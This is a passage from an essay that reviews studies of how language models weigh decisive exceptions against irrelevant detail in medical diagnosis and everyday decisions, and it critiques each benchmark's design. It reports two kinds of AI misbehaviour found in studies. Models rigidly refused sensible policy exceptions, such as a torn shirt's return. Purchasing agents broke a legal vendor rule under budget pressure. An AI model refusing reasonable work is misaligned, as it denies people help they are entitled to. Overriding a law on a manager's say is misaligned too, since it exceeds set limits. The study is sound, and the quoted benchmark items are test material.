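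The second figure probably understates performance. There were only ten examples of each of four tasks, and some of the official answers are debatable. Metformin could well lower this woman's blood sugar while endangering her, so her record doesn't clearly contradict the claim that her blood sugar will improve.

MedEinst shows the same gap. At least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each trap diagnosis likely. When the models had to make the diagnosis themselves, none got more than about 29 percent of the traps right after solving the matching control. Either the models failed to apply relevant knowledge, or these diagnoses are easier to accept when proposed than to reach unaided.

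### Do stronger models have stronger priors?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more controls than any other single model, yet both had trap rates above 50 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that models which learn the usual patterns more thoroughly become worse at detecting evidence against them, an effect they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness." If they are right, more capable models will be worse at judging exceptions.

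Their own results barely support this. Across the 15 single models, the correlation between controls solved and trap rate is about .5, but it drops to about .26 without the two weakest models, which named third diseases unusually often. The share of traps that a model got right after solving the control correlates with controls solved at about +.4, so on this measure the better diagnosticians did somewhat better. Trap rate also didn't rise with size in the Qwen3 family, where it was 54 percent for the model with 14 billion parameters and 43 percent for those with 32 billion and 235 billion.

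Chen and colleagues also built a diagnostic system around the 32-billion-parameter model. The system weighs the evidence for and against each candidate disease before choosing a diagnosis. It solved the most controls, 69.5 percent, and had the lowest trap rate, 33.8 percent. It was trained on 853 cases from the same source, so the comparison with the other models isn't quite fair, but the result is still evidence against a general trade-off between diagnosing well and noticing exceptions.

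A later experiment on drug safety also counts against the claim. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 89 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differ in a detail such as the patient's age or kidney function, which usually determines whether a safety warning applies. On average, models were right on 58 percent of the questions where a warning applied and 37 percent of those where it no longer did. They had trouble dropping a familiar warning, and often kept it even after acknowledging the fact that canceled it.

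But the stronger models were better at dropping the warning when they should. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correctly dropped it 10 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for GPT-5 and 78 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best at answering both questions in a pair correctly, but it did so in only 48 percent of pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of options. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.2 got 29 percent of the pairs right, compared with 38 percent for GPT-5.

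Models don't generally stick to a first impression either. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted evidence for a wrong diagnosis into medical cases. Accuracy fell by up to 26.7 percentage points, and models moved toward the wrong diagnosis even when the case already contained enough evidence to settle the diagnosis. If the models had relied too heavily on their priors, the inserted evidence would have affected them less.

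### A tie-breaker or a broken leg?

A more basic reason to doubt that MedEinst measures the strength of priors is that Chen and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. When two diagnoses are equally probable, any fact that favors one makes it the better answer. Suppose that a past blood clot is twice as common among patients with an embolism as among similar patients with a collapsed lung. If the two diagnoses were equally probable beforehand, learning of a past clot would raise the probability of an embolism to .67. A fact of the same strength would lower Professor X's chance of going to the movies only from .90 to .82.

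The swap has a somewhat larger effect than this suggests, because it also removes a fact that supported the first diagnosis. If removing that fact and adding the new one each change the odds by a factor of 3, the rival diagnosis goes from even odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of .90. The trap then has a clear answer, but only because two moderately strong facts changed, and neither change had to overcome a confident prediction.

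Grove and Meehl required near certainty both that the fact is objective and that it has the consequence in question. The young man's past clot meets the first requirement but not the second. People who have had a clot in the leg can also have a collapsed lung, and he is a typical candidate, as a young male smoker with a family history of the condition. A doctor who saw him would want a scan before settling on either diagnosis.

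The near ties may also explain why even the best single models solved only about half of the controls. If two diagnoses are equally probable, even a perfect diagnostician will be right only about half the time, and some of the solved controls must be lucky guesses. A model that ignored the changed line and chose between the two diseases using the rest of the narrative would solve about half the controls and fail the trap matching each one it solved. Chen and colleagues' own system scored 69.5 percent, which suggests that the narratives contain more information than the source probabilities imply, unless the system had learned quirks of the synthetic patients.

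MedEinst is decent evidence that models often fail to update on one relevant line in a file. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle a rare fact that contradicts a strong rule. A model that does badly on the first task could still do well on the second, since a stronger fact should be easier to act on.

### The patient without a brain

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) planted facts that are much harder to dispute. Their test, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. At least two of three physicians had to agree that each question was reasonable for a new medical graduate.

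One question concerns a lethargic 40-year-old on life support who takes warfarin and aspirin, both of which make bleeding more likely. He has "Nobrain syndrome," an invented condition in which the patient has no brain, and a recording of his brain waves lacks the normal rhythm. The options are scanning for bleeding in the skull, scanning for stroke, repeating the brain-wave recording, reversing the warfarin, and obtaining more history. The correct answer is to obtain more history, but GPT-4o chose to reverse the warfarin. Kim and colleagues report that its explanation cited a possible hemorrhage inside the skull.

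This question is closer to a broken leg than anything in MedEinst. Nobody without a brain can have a brain hemorrhage, so the likelihood ratio is zero, and the fact would reverse any prediction short of certainty. Applying it also requires no theory that doctors might dispute. In another question, a man who has lived his whole life on a space station appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and a blood pressure that would be alarming on Earth. The correct response is to try to wake him, but GPT-4o recommended a drug to raise his blood pressure.

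Five physicians averaged 66 percent on the test. The best models in the original study, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 52 and 48 percent. The physicians fell for some of the traps too, and most of them chose a wrong answer on 20 of the questions.

Newer models soon caught up. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave them the same questions, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 percent. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were statistically level with the physicians. On the 20 questions that most physicians had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11. By January 2026, this test no longer supported the claim that models are less flexible than doctors. There seem to be no published scores on mARC-QA or MedEinst for models from late 2026.

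Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the questions, which have been public since early 2025. The comparison with physicians is also imprecise. It included only five, so the true average for physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 75 percent.

A bigger weakness is that mARC-QA has no control cases. Every question contains a trap, and 53 of the 100 offer the option of seeking more information, so a model that distrusts obvious answers could do well. Some models seem to look for tricks too readily. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9 percent on genuine riddles but only 50.7 percent on questions that resemble riddles but have a literal answer. On about half of these look-alikes, the models reasoned as if there were a trick. Memorization probably inflated the score on genuine riddles, but it can't explain the low score on the look-alikes. Without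 ordinary cases for comparison, there is no way to tell whether newer models do better on mARC-QA because they judge exceptions better or only because they expect more of them.

### The torn shirt

Models look most rigid when the rule is a written policy. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked people and models to imagine working in customer service for a company that takes back shirts only in their original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people who read this version, 72.7 percent said they would process the return. The models refused the vast majority of the time, and o1 explained that the shirt was not in its original condition.

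There were ten such scenarios, each in six versions that varied the size of the violation or the strength of the excuse. The 303 American participants each answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario. When flour for a friend's birthday cake cost one cent more than the friend's $10 limit, 92.3 percent would buy it. Most would also deliver a pizza to someone a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery area, but only about 9 percent would do so at 15 miles. The models, from 2024 and 2025, mostly refused regardless of the version. People were significantly more lenient than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, and more lenient than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

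The shirt looks like a genuine exception. Presumably the policy exists to stop customers from returning shirts they have damaged, and this customer didn't damage the shirt. One could even argue it is in its original condition. In the flour case, no special fact defeats the purpose of the friend's limit, and people just think a cent is too little to matter.

Other experiments have found both rigid and pliable behavior. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that decline to help users get around rules, even unjust or absurd ones. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), most of the twelve models tested as purchasing agents always obeyed a strictly worded legal requirement about which vendors they could use, as long as nothing else was at stake. But an agent could abandon the requirement if a manager with a tight budget asked it to put saving money first. In 96 percent of more than 6,000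 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. A tight budget doesn't suspend the law, so these failures are more like false overrides than missed exceptions.

DiSorbo and colleagues also tried to make models more flexible. Telling them to reason by an ethical theory did little. For example, when told to reason as a consequentialist, GPT-4o wrote that paying the extra cent might upset the friend. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, worked much better. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by 42.6 percentage points on average. Training on people's yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and training on just 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. Much of the improvement carried over to scenarios outside the training examples, where the gap was 23.6 points. The explanations may not be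 essential, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash came slightly closer to people's answers when trained without them.

The standard in this study is human approval. We can check whether Professor X went to the movies, but no later event can prove that refusing the shirt was a mistake. Matching people's refusal rates is also different from being right. A model that always accepted the torn shirt would agree with the majority but miss the human rate by 27.3 points. For the pizza just outside the delivery area, always siding with the majority would leave a gap of 40.4 points.

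A policy is also an instruction, and there are reasons to obey an instruction that don't apply to a forecast. The friend who set the price limit is entitled to have it respected, but no one has a similar claim to have the .90 forecast followed once the professor has broken his leg. A model that refuses every return might therefore still readily depart from a statistical rule, so its refusal rate can't be used as a rate of missed exceptions.

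Human approval is an especially poor standard for judging overrides of statistical rules, because people tend to override them too often. US federal probation officers often justified raising someone's risk level by citing drug use, which the score already included. A model fine-tuned on those explanations would presumably learn to count drug use twice, so it would agree with the officers more often but predict less accurately.

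## Experiments that plant uninformative detail

A model that abandoned the familiar answer whenever a case contained something odd would do well on a test like mARC-QA, where every question contains a trap, but it would make many false overrides in ordinary cases. Researchers can test for this error by adding details that should not affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

### Dilution

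Psychologists first tested the effect of irrelevant detail on people. In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect: useful evidence about a person influences people's judgments less when irrelevant details accompany it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes later experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, in which participants predicted things about a man named David, such as his grade point average. Irrelevant facts about David made their predictions less extreme. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the experimenters had picked the facts at random from the person's history. People apparently assume that whoever wrote a description had a reason for including each detail.

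Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, told participants about a series of thefts with two suspects and asked them after each clue how likely each suspect was to be guilty. Some clues pointed to one suspect. Others only described the investigation and were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so their likelihood ratio was exactly 1. Participants changed their estimates after 76 percent of these empty clues, and the average change across all empty clues was 14 percentage points. Many returned to exactly 50 percent, even when earlier clues strongly favored one suspect. When participants instead saw an explicit message that there was no new information, the average change fell to 5 points and the returns to 50 percent almost disappeared.

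Not every experiment finds dilution. Albertazzi and colleagues mention a 2004 study in which people making inferences from draws of colored balls largely ignored the neutral draws. Dilution also differs from the error in Jones's case, because it only weakens a prediction, moving it from .75 toward .5, whereas Jones's clinician went past .5 and predicted the opposite outcome.

Nobody seems to have repeated the classic dilution experiments on language models. The nearest result comes from *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), which added new evidence to patients' cases and recorded how the predicted risk changed. Over 4,545 updates, neutral evidence did not change the prediction, and redundant evidence left it the same 97 percent of the time. Evidence that the patient was getting better or worse had much larger effects. So extra text doesn't automatically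 disturb a model's judgment. But an uninformative detail can still suggest a particular wrong answer, as the mother problem did.

### Jokes, aunts and goldfish

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of suggestive detail. They started with MedQA, a bank of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, GPT-4o took a medical term from one of the wrong answers and wrote a sentence that used the term but gave no useful information about the patient. The researchers added these sentences to the questions and called the resulting test MedDistractQA.

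There are two versions. In the "nonliteral" version, the medical term has a non-medical meaning, as when a patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. In the "bystander" version, the medical fact concerns someone other than the patient, such as a relative or a relative's pet. One example is an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

In one nonliteral item, a 6-year-old boy has painful urination and cloudy red urine, and the model has to identify the kind of virus responsible. The usual cause is an adenovirus, which has double-stranded DNA. In the added sentence, the patient jokes that his favorite mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, which it identified as parvovirus, even though it noted that parvovirus doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

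GPT-4o answered as if the added detail were relevant, much like the people who read about David. That is a sensible assumption in an exam, where question writers seldom include irrelevant detail, so part of the error may come from the exam format. The assumption is less safe with a doctor's notes, which contain many details that nobody meant as clues.

Adding the nonliteral sentences lowered accuracy by 2 to 18 percent across models, and adding the bystander sentences lowered it by 1 to 18 percent. Proprietary models lost a little under 4 percent on average with either kind, and general-purpose open models lost almost 11 percent. Models that did better on the original questions lost less, with correlations of about .7 or higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Extra training on medical text made no consistent difference.

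Telling models to ignore irrelevant information didn't help significantly either. The models still had to work out which sentence was irrelevant, and GPT-4o had taken the boy's joke for a clue. The people who stopped diluting their predictions had received different information. They had learned that the details were random, so nobody had selected them for a reason. Telling a model that some of the sentences were inserted at random would be a closer comparison.

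Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models*, repeated the experiment with 2,904 neurosurgery board questions and 28 models, planting only nonliteral sentences. Every model lost accuracy. Proprietary models lost 1.4 to 6.7 percent, and general open models lost 5.6 to 20.4 percent. One model that had passed the exam now failed it.

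In the earlier worked example, a judge who wrongly overrode the rule in more than about 2 percent of ordinary cases did more harm than good. A model that loses 4 percent of its correct answers because of one uninformative sentence would exceed that limit. However, GPT-4o wrote these sentences to imitate wrong answers, and few remarks in a real file would resemble a wrong answer so closely.

It is also unclear from MedDistractQA why accuracy fell. The false clue may have misled the models, or any additional text may have made the question harder. The second explanation is plausible, because the effect of adding excerpts from a standard medical textbook ranged from a 10 percent loss in accuracy to a 2 percent gain.

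### Following the parrot

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son et al., 2026) provides better evidence on this point and the newest scores. It introduces MedQA-TD, a harder set of distracting sentences, each aimed at a particular wrong answer. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote eight candidate sentences of each type for every wrong answer. From those that suggested only the intended wrong answer, the researchers kept the one that drew GPT-OSS-120B most strongly toward an error. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and agreed that none of the added sentences changed the correct answer.

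The table gives results for six of the nine entries that Hong and colleagues tested. Losses are in percentage points, averaged over the two types of sentence.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Loss on MedDistractQA | Loss on MedQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 63.4% | 13.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 77.5% | 7.5 | 20.5 |
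| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9% | 7.5 | 20.3 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3% | 8.1 | 21.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 74.6% | 9.1 | 19.5 |

The researchers picked the most damaging sentence out of many, so the MedQA-TD losses show how badly such a sentence can mislead these models but don't estimate how often an ordinary file would. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3-8B considerably, but it still lost 20 points.

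These are all small models, and the stronger ones in the 2025 experiments, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, are now well out of date. No MedDistractQA scores seem to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. Since better models lost less accuracy in 2025, the leading ones would probably lose very little on the original sentences. It is harder to guess how they would do on sentences selected to mislead them.

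Hong and colleagues also tested four models with irrelevant sentences that pointed to the correct answer. Accuracy was 78.5 percent, compared with 65.0 percent when the researchers prevented the models from using the added sentence. When the sentence pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy was 40.8 percent, compared with 64.4 percent when the models could not use it. So the added sentences drew the models toward whichever answer they pointed to, rather than just confusing them.

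In one MedQA-TD question, an aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama 3.1 8B changes its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells (both are abnormal blood cells). When it reasons in writing, it calls the parrot a red herring but still uses it as a clue. In the MedEinst experiments, by contrast, GPT-5 often mentioned a decisive fact but gave it too little weight. In both cases, what the model wrote about a fact is a poor guide to how much that fact affected its answer.

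This may be why telling models to ignore irrelevant information did little in the 2026 tests, where it changed their MedQA-TD accuracy by half a point or less.

### Deleting what doesn't fit

EXCISE is also the name of a method that finds and removes the distracting sentence. Language models process each word partly by drawing on earlier words, through a mechanism called attention. EXCISE blocks attention to each sentence of the case in turn and picks the one whose removal most reduces the lead of the model's current answer over the runner-up.

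That sentence could easily be the most important finding in the case, so EXCISE runs a second check that compares the model's internal representation of the sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. The sentence stays blocked only if the two are unusually dissimilar.

The method raised accuracy on MedQA-TD by 17 to 23 points in three small models and lowered it by about 2 points on questions with no added sentence. Without the second check, it lowered accuracy on those questions by 8 to 10 points because it kept removing real evidence. With the check, it corrected 71 to 81 percent of the answers that the added sentence had turned from right to wrong. It requires access to a model's internals and a list of possible answers, so nobody could use it through an ordinary chat service.

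A genuine broken-leg fact may also be both influential and unlike everything else in the file. In a file about Professor X's taste in films, a line about a hip cast is an obvious candidate for deletion. Hong and colleagues found little sign of this problem in the original exam questions, where the most influential sentence was the worst fit only about as often as chance would predict. But the facts in an exam case usually belong together, unlike those in Professor X's file. Testing the method on cases with a planted decisive fact would show whether it makes models miss genuine exceptions.

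The method would also do little about Jones. A difficult relationship with his mother fits into a psychiatric history, so the second check would probably leave it in. Even among the artificial sentences, the check missed those about bystanders more often than the others, perhaps because a relative's illness resembles an ordinary family history.

### Tests that allow "no effect"

In all of these exam questions, a model has to choose a diagnosis or another medical answer, but it doesn't have to rate how much the added detail matters. A script concordance test requires that rating. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that each item describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or a treatment, and then adds one new piece of information. The test-taker rates how the new information affects the proposal, typically from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely),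 with zero meaning no effect.

There is no answer key in the usual sense. A panel of experts takes the test, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it. The usual formula is:

credit = panelists who chose this answer / panelists who chose the most popular answer

Suppose an item describes a woman with sudden chest pain, proposes pulmonary embolism as the diagnosis, and adds that her heart rate is slightly raised. A hypothetical panel of ten physicians splits as follows.

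| Answer | Panelists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| +1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.2 |

A test-taker who answers +2 earns a fifth of a point. The panelists would average .84, so even a typical expert would not score 100 percent, and scores on these tests look low compared with those on ordinary exams.

For their preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave four language models 750 such questions from ten medical datasets. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o did best of the four models, with 63.6 percent.

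The version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest with 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5 percent and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1. Some models matched or outperformed medical students, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

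McCoy and colleagues found that models lost points by choosing the extreme answers too often and by often failing to recognize that new information should change nothing. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes their finding that models trained to reason "Underused the 0 response." The student newspaper The Gateway, which spoke to McCoy, reports in *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* that he found red herrings in about 30 percent of the questions, and that models treated these as significant about 90 percent of the time.

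If that figure is right, the models did worse than chance, since picking one of five answers at random would give something other than 0 only 80 percent of the time. The models can't have been answering at random overall, so they must have been biased against answering that a fact had no effect.

The wording of the question may encourage this, because asking how a new fact changes a diagnosis suggests that it does. Most exam questions also reward finding a use for every fact. Models avoid answers similar to "no change" elsewhere too. When Guo, Yan and colleagues (*CLEAR*, 2026) removed the correct diagnosis from the options for difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" only about half the time.

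### Doubts about the scoring

The scoring method has serious weaknesses because it bases credit on the panel's votes. In the chest pain example, 0 earns full credit and +1 earns most of it, but a raised heart rate either is or isn't more common in embolism patients than in similar patients without one, and the votes can't settle which. If five more physicians joined the panel and all chose +1, the credit for answering 0 would drop from full to five-ninths, even though the medical facts hadn't changed.

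The standard defense of partial credit is that experienced doctors disagree about uncertain cases, and that partial credit reflects this better than assuming one right answer. That seems reasonable for judging whether a student thinks like a doctor, but less persuasive for judging whether a fact is informative, which could often be checked against records of patients with known outcomes. The record of human overrides is another reason not to treat expert opinion as settling which details matter.

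Another weakness is that the scoring rewards caution. A test-taker who answered 0 to every item would miss every broken leg but could still score 58 percent, about what OpenAI's o1-preview scored in McCoy's study. This would happen if 30 percent of the items were red herrings, on which a 0 earns full credit, and a 0 earned an average credit of .4 on the rest.

The scoring also penalizes a model for giving a stronger answer than most panelists. Suppose six of ten panelists answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. A model that answers +2 has the direction right but gets only half a point. A low score might therefore mean that a model reads evidence correctly but gives more extreme ratings than doctors do, which would be a much smaller fault than failing to spot an irrelevant fact. For this reason, the 90 percent figure is more informative than the total scores, although it would be more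 useful still if it distinguished a +1 from a +2.

The total scores also fit poorly with the suggestion that reasoning makes models overreact. The University of Alberta's summary, *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), states that some recent improvements in AI reasoning made the overconfidence worse. Yet o3, which reasons before answering, had the highest total score. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons and did badly, so the effect may depend more on how developers train a particular model than on whether it reasons.

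### Real emergency cases

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, built a similar test of 194 cases and 787 items from the notes of a large hospital's emergency department. In each case, the evidence arrives in stages, such as a physical examination followed by a lab result, and the model rates its effect on one of three to five possible diagnoses. The model also re-ranks all the diagnoses at every stage. Two emergency physicians scored each item independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

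A later version of the study tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured the models' agreement with the physicians by weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Seven models scored between .65 and .69, and the small model Phi-4 scored .54.

The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6 percent of the time. Mehandru and colleagues don't give a weighted kappa for that comparison, so it is unclear whether the models agreed with the physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other. With only three physicians, one person's opinion often decided the official answer.

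Giving the models a physician's reason for each rating raised GPT-5.2's score from .68 to .80. We can't learn much from this improvement, because the reasons sometimes revealed the answer. One reason was that a raised heart rate is a nonspecific sign, which nearly amounts to saying that the rating should be 0.

The counts of ratings other than 0 are the most relevant figures here. If they cover all 787 items, the models differed greatly in how often they gave such ratings.

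| Model | Ratings other than 0 | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 318 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 323 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 354 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 418 | 53% |
| Phi-4 | 672 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 737 | 94% |

GPT-5.2 apparently answered 0 ("no meaningful change") more than half the time, so not all language models avoid that answer. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered 0 slightly more often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 far less often. Without knowing how often the physicians answered 0, we can't tell whether GPT-5.2's frequent 0s reflect good judgment or a habit of missing evidence. Its agreement with the physicians doesn't settle the question, because it was almost the same as that of models that answered 0 less often.

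### The parrot and the mother problem

The mistake by Jones's clinician was much easier to justify than GPT-4o's virus answer. The mother problem concerned the patient himself, it came from a trained observer, and a well-known theory explained why it mattered, whereas no theory connects an aunt's parrot to her nephew's blood cells. The mother problem may even have been slightly informative.

Results with absurd details are therefore stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. A model that is swayed by the parrot can't be trusted with the mother problem, but a model that ignores the parrot might still be swayed by Jones's mother. Greater knowledge could even make that mistake more likely, because a model that has read a lot of psychiatry can think of many reasons why a mother might matter. Knowledgeable baseball fans similarly abandoned a good rule more often than the others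 did.

The multiple-choice format also limits the comparison, because the planted term matches one of the listed answers. Researchers at Amazon avoided this in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* by adding irrelevant sentences to cases where the model has to supply its own diagnosis. Trained clinicians also reviewed the cases, which should make the details more plausible.

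Script concordance items are closer to Jones's case because they use ordinary clinical facts that a student might well find significant. But they measure how far a belief moves, and a false override occurs only if the belief moves far enough to reverse the prediction. An answer of −1 would be a good response to the detail about Jones's mother, but predicting that he won't respond to therapy would still be wrong. A model could overreact slightly to every red herring in McCoy's test and never override a strong rule.

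ER-Reason comes nearest to measuring false overrides, because its models rank the diagnoses after each new fact. One could count how often a fact that the physicians rated 0 changed the top-ranked diagnosis. Mehandru and colleagues report how well the models' rankings match the physicians' and how often the top diagnosis is correct at each stage, but not this count.

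## Paired experiments that measure both errors

A model can score well on a test made up only of traps, such as mARC-QA, by always giving the exceptional answer, and on a test made up only of irrelevant details by never giving it. To find out whether a model can tell the difference, researchers have to compare its answers to the same case with and without the decisive fact. MedEinst's pairs come close to this design, but its main score counts only failures to change the diagnosis. The most careful experiment that counts both errors grew out of a question about a car wash.

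### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away if they want to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday on February 13 that a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending walking had spread worldwide. ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the car might get dirty on the way. Gemini recommended driving when a Taiwanese influencer asked it the same question.

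In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question for the AI company Opper. When asked once, 42 models chose walking. When asked ten more times, only five chose driving every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent chose driving.

Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer on the single try, but based it on the strange argument that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. It gave the wrong answer on all ten repeats, with much the same argument.

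Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore ambiguous. A model might recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because the model generally tends to recommend driving. If the errand is instead to buy a gift card there, a model that recommended driving for the first reason should switch to walking, and one that did so for the second will not.

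### Shifting and gating

Li and colleagues first studied how the answer depends on distance. They asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, about car washes and coffee shops at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Walking to the coffee shop makes sense if it is close. The researchers computed how probable each answer was as the model's next word, without having the model write a response, and combined the two probabilities into a score.

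score = ln [P(walk) / P(drive)]

A positive score favors walking. A score of 2.2 means odds of 9 to 1, the same odds the sociologist gave that Professor X would go to the movies.

The need to have the car there could affect this score in two ways. If it *gates* the decision, distance has no effect, and the model favors driving as strongly at 10 meters as at 10 kilometers. If it only *shifts* the decision, the score still falls with distance as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point. In that case, the model will recommend walking whenever the car wash is close enough that its bias toward walking short distances outweighs the shift.

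All seven models showed a shift. The car-wash and coffee curves had nearly the same shape, with correlations between .80 and .97. Questions about filling up at a gas station and replacing a flat tire gave similar results.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it favored driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
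| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to recommend driving to a car wash 100 meters away. It was right mainly because it barely favored walking even for coffee, and its shift toward driving for the car wash was one of the smaller ones. Qwen3-4B's shift was four times as large, but it still recommended walking.

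Li and colleagues treat the shift as evidence that the models don't really reason from the constraint. That seems too strong, because the likelihood-ratio formula also produces a shift. Multiplying odds by a fixed ratio is the same as adding a fixed amount to their logarithm, so the broken leg, with its ratio of 1/200, shifts the professor's score by −5.3. The models' shifts are too small. The smallest corresponds to a ratio of about 1/7, although practically nobody walks to a car wash to get a car washed. In two further experiments, on the price of a service and the distance to carry something heavy, the curves again had similar shapes, but the shift was large enough for most models to answer correctly at every value.

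A gate is still safer, since no amount of initial confidence can outweigh it. The experiment also measured only the models' first inclination, because they could not reason in writing.

### One hundred scenarios in four versions

To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday questions. In each conflict scenario, an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price favors one action, but an unstated constraint rules it out. Fourteen models averaged 84.2 percent accuracy on the questions where the constraint applied, but only 61.5 percent on "presence" constraints, where some object has to be at the destination. Accuracy also fell as cues got stronger. In 19 scenarios written with three cue strengths, it was 84 percent with the weakest cue and 70 percent with the strongest.

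When the researchers rewrote the scenarios to remove the constraint, average accuracy was only 73.9 percent. This suggests that models were applying constraints that no longer existed, but the rewrites changed too much else to confirm this. Of the 100 rewrites the researchers checked, only 4 were close enough to the originals to count as minimal pairs.

They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in four versions each. One of them involves a couch.

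| Version | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None, so the constraint applies | A couch |
| Removed | One fact, so the constraint no longer applies | A lamp instead of the couch |
| Explicit | A clause stating the constraint | The couch is too heavy to carry |
| SalienceControl | An irrelevant clause of similar length | The couch has a light gray cover |

Five people judged every version of 141 candidate scenarios, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. At least four of the five had to agree on the better action. Two auditors then compared the Active and Removed versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. The selection rules were set before any model was given the scenarios.

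The researchers also dropped some scenarios because the constraint was only probable. One assumed that jewelry stores don't replace watch batteries, but many do. Excluding these scenarios makes the correct answers clearer, but it also leaves out facts like Jones's mother problem, which should shift a prediction without reversing it.

Li and colleagues score each model by its selectivity. In CORE-100, the exceptional answer is the action the constraint would require, such as driving to the car wash.

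selectivity = P(exceptional answer, constraint present) − P(exceptional answer, constraint removed)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always gives the exceptional answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, and models that never give it or flip a coin also score 0.

### What the pairs revealed

Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The last row of the table gives the results for the people who validated the scenarios.

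| Model | Exceptional answer, constraint present | Exceptional answer, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .99 | .12 | .876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | .96 | .12 | .843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .99 | .17 | .826 |
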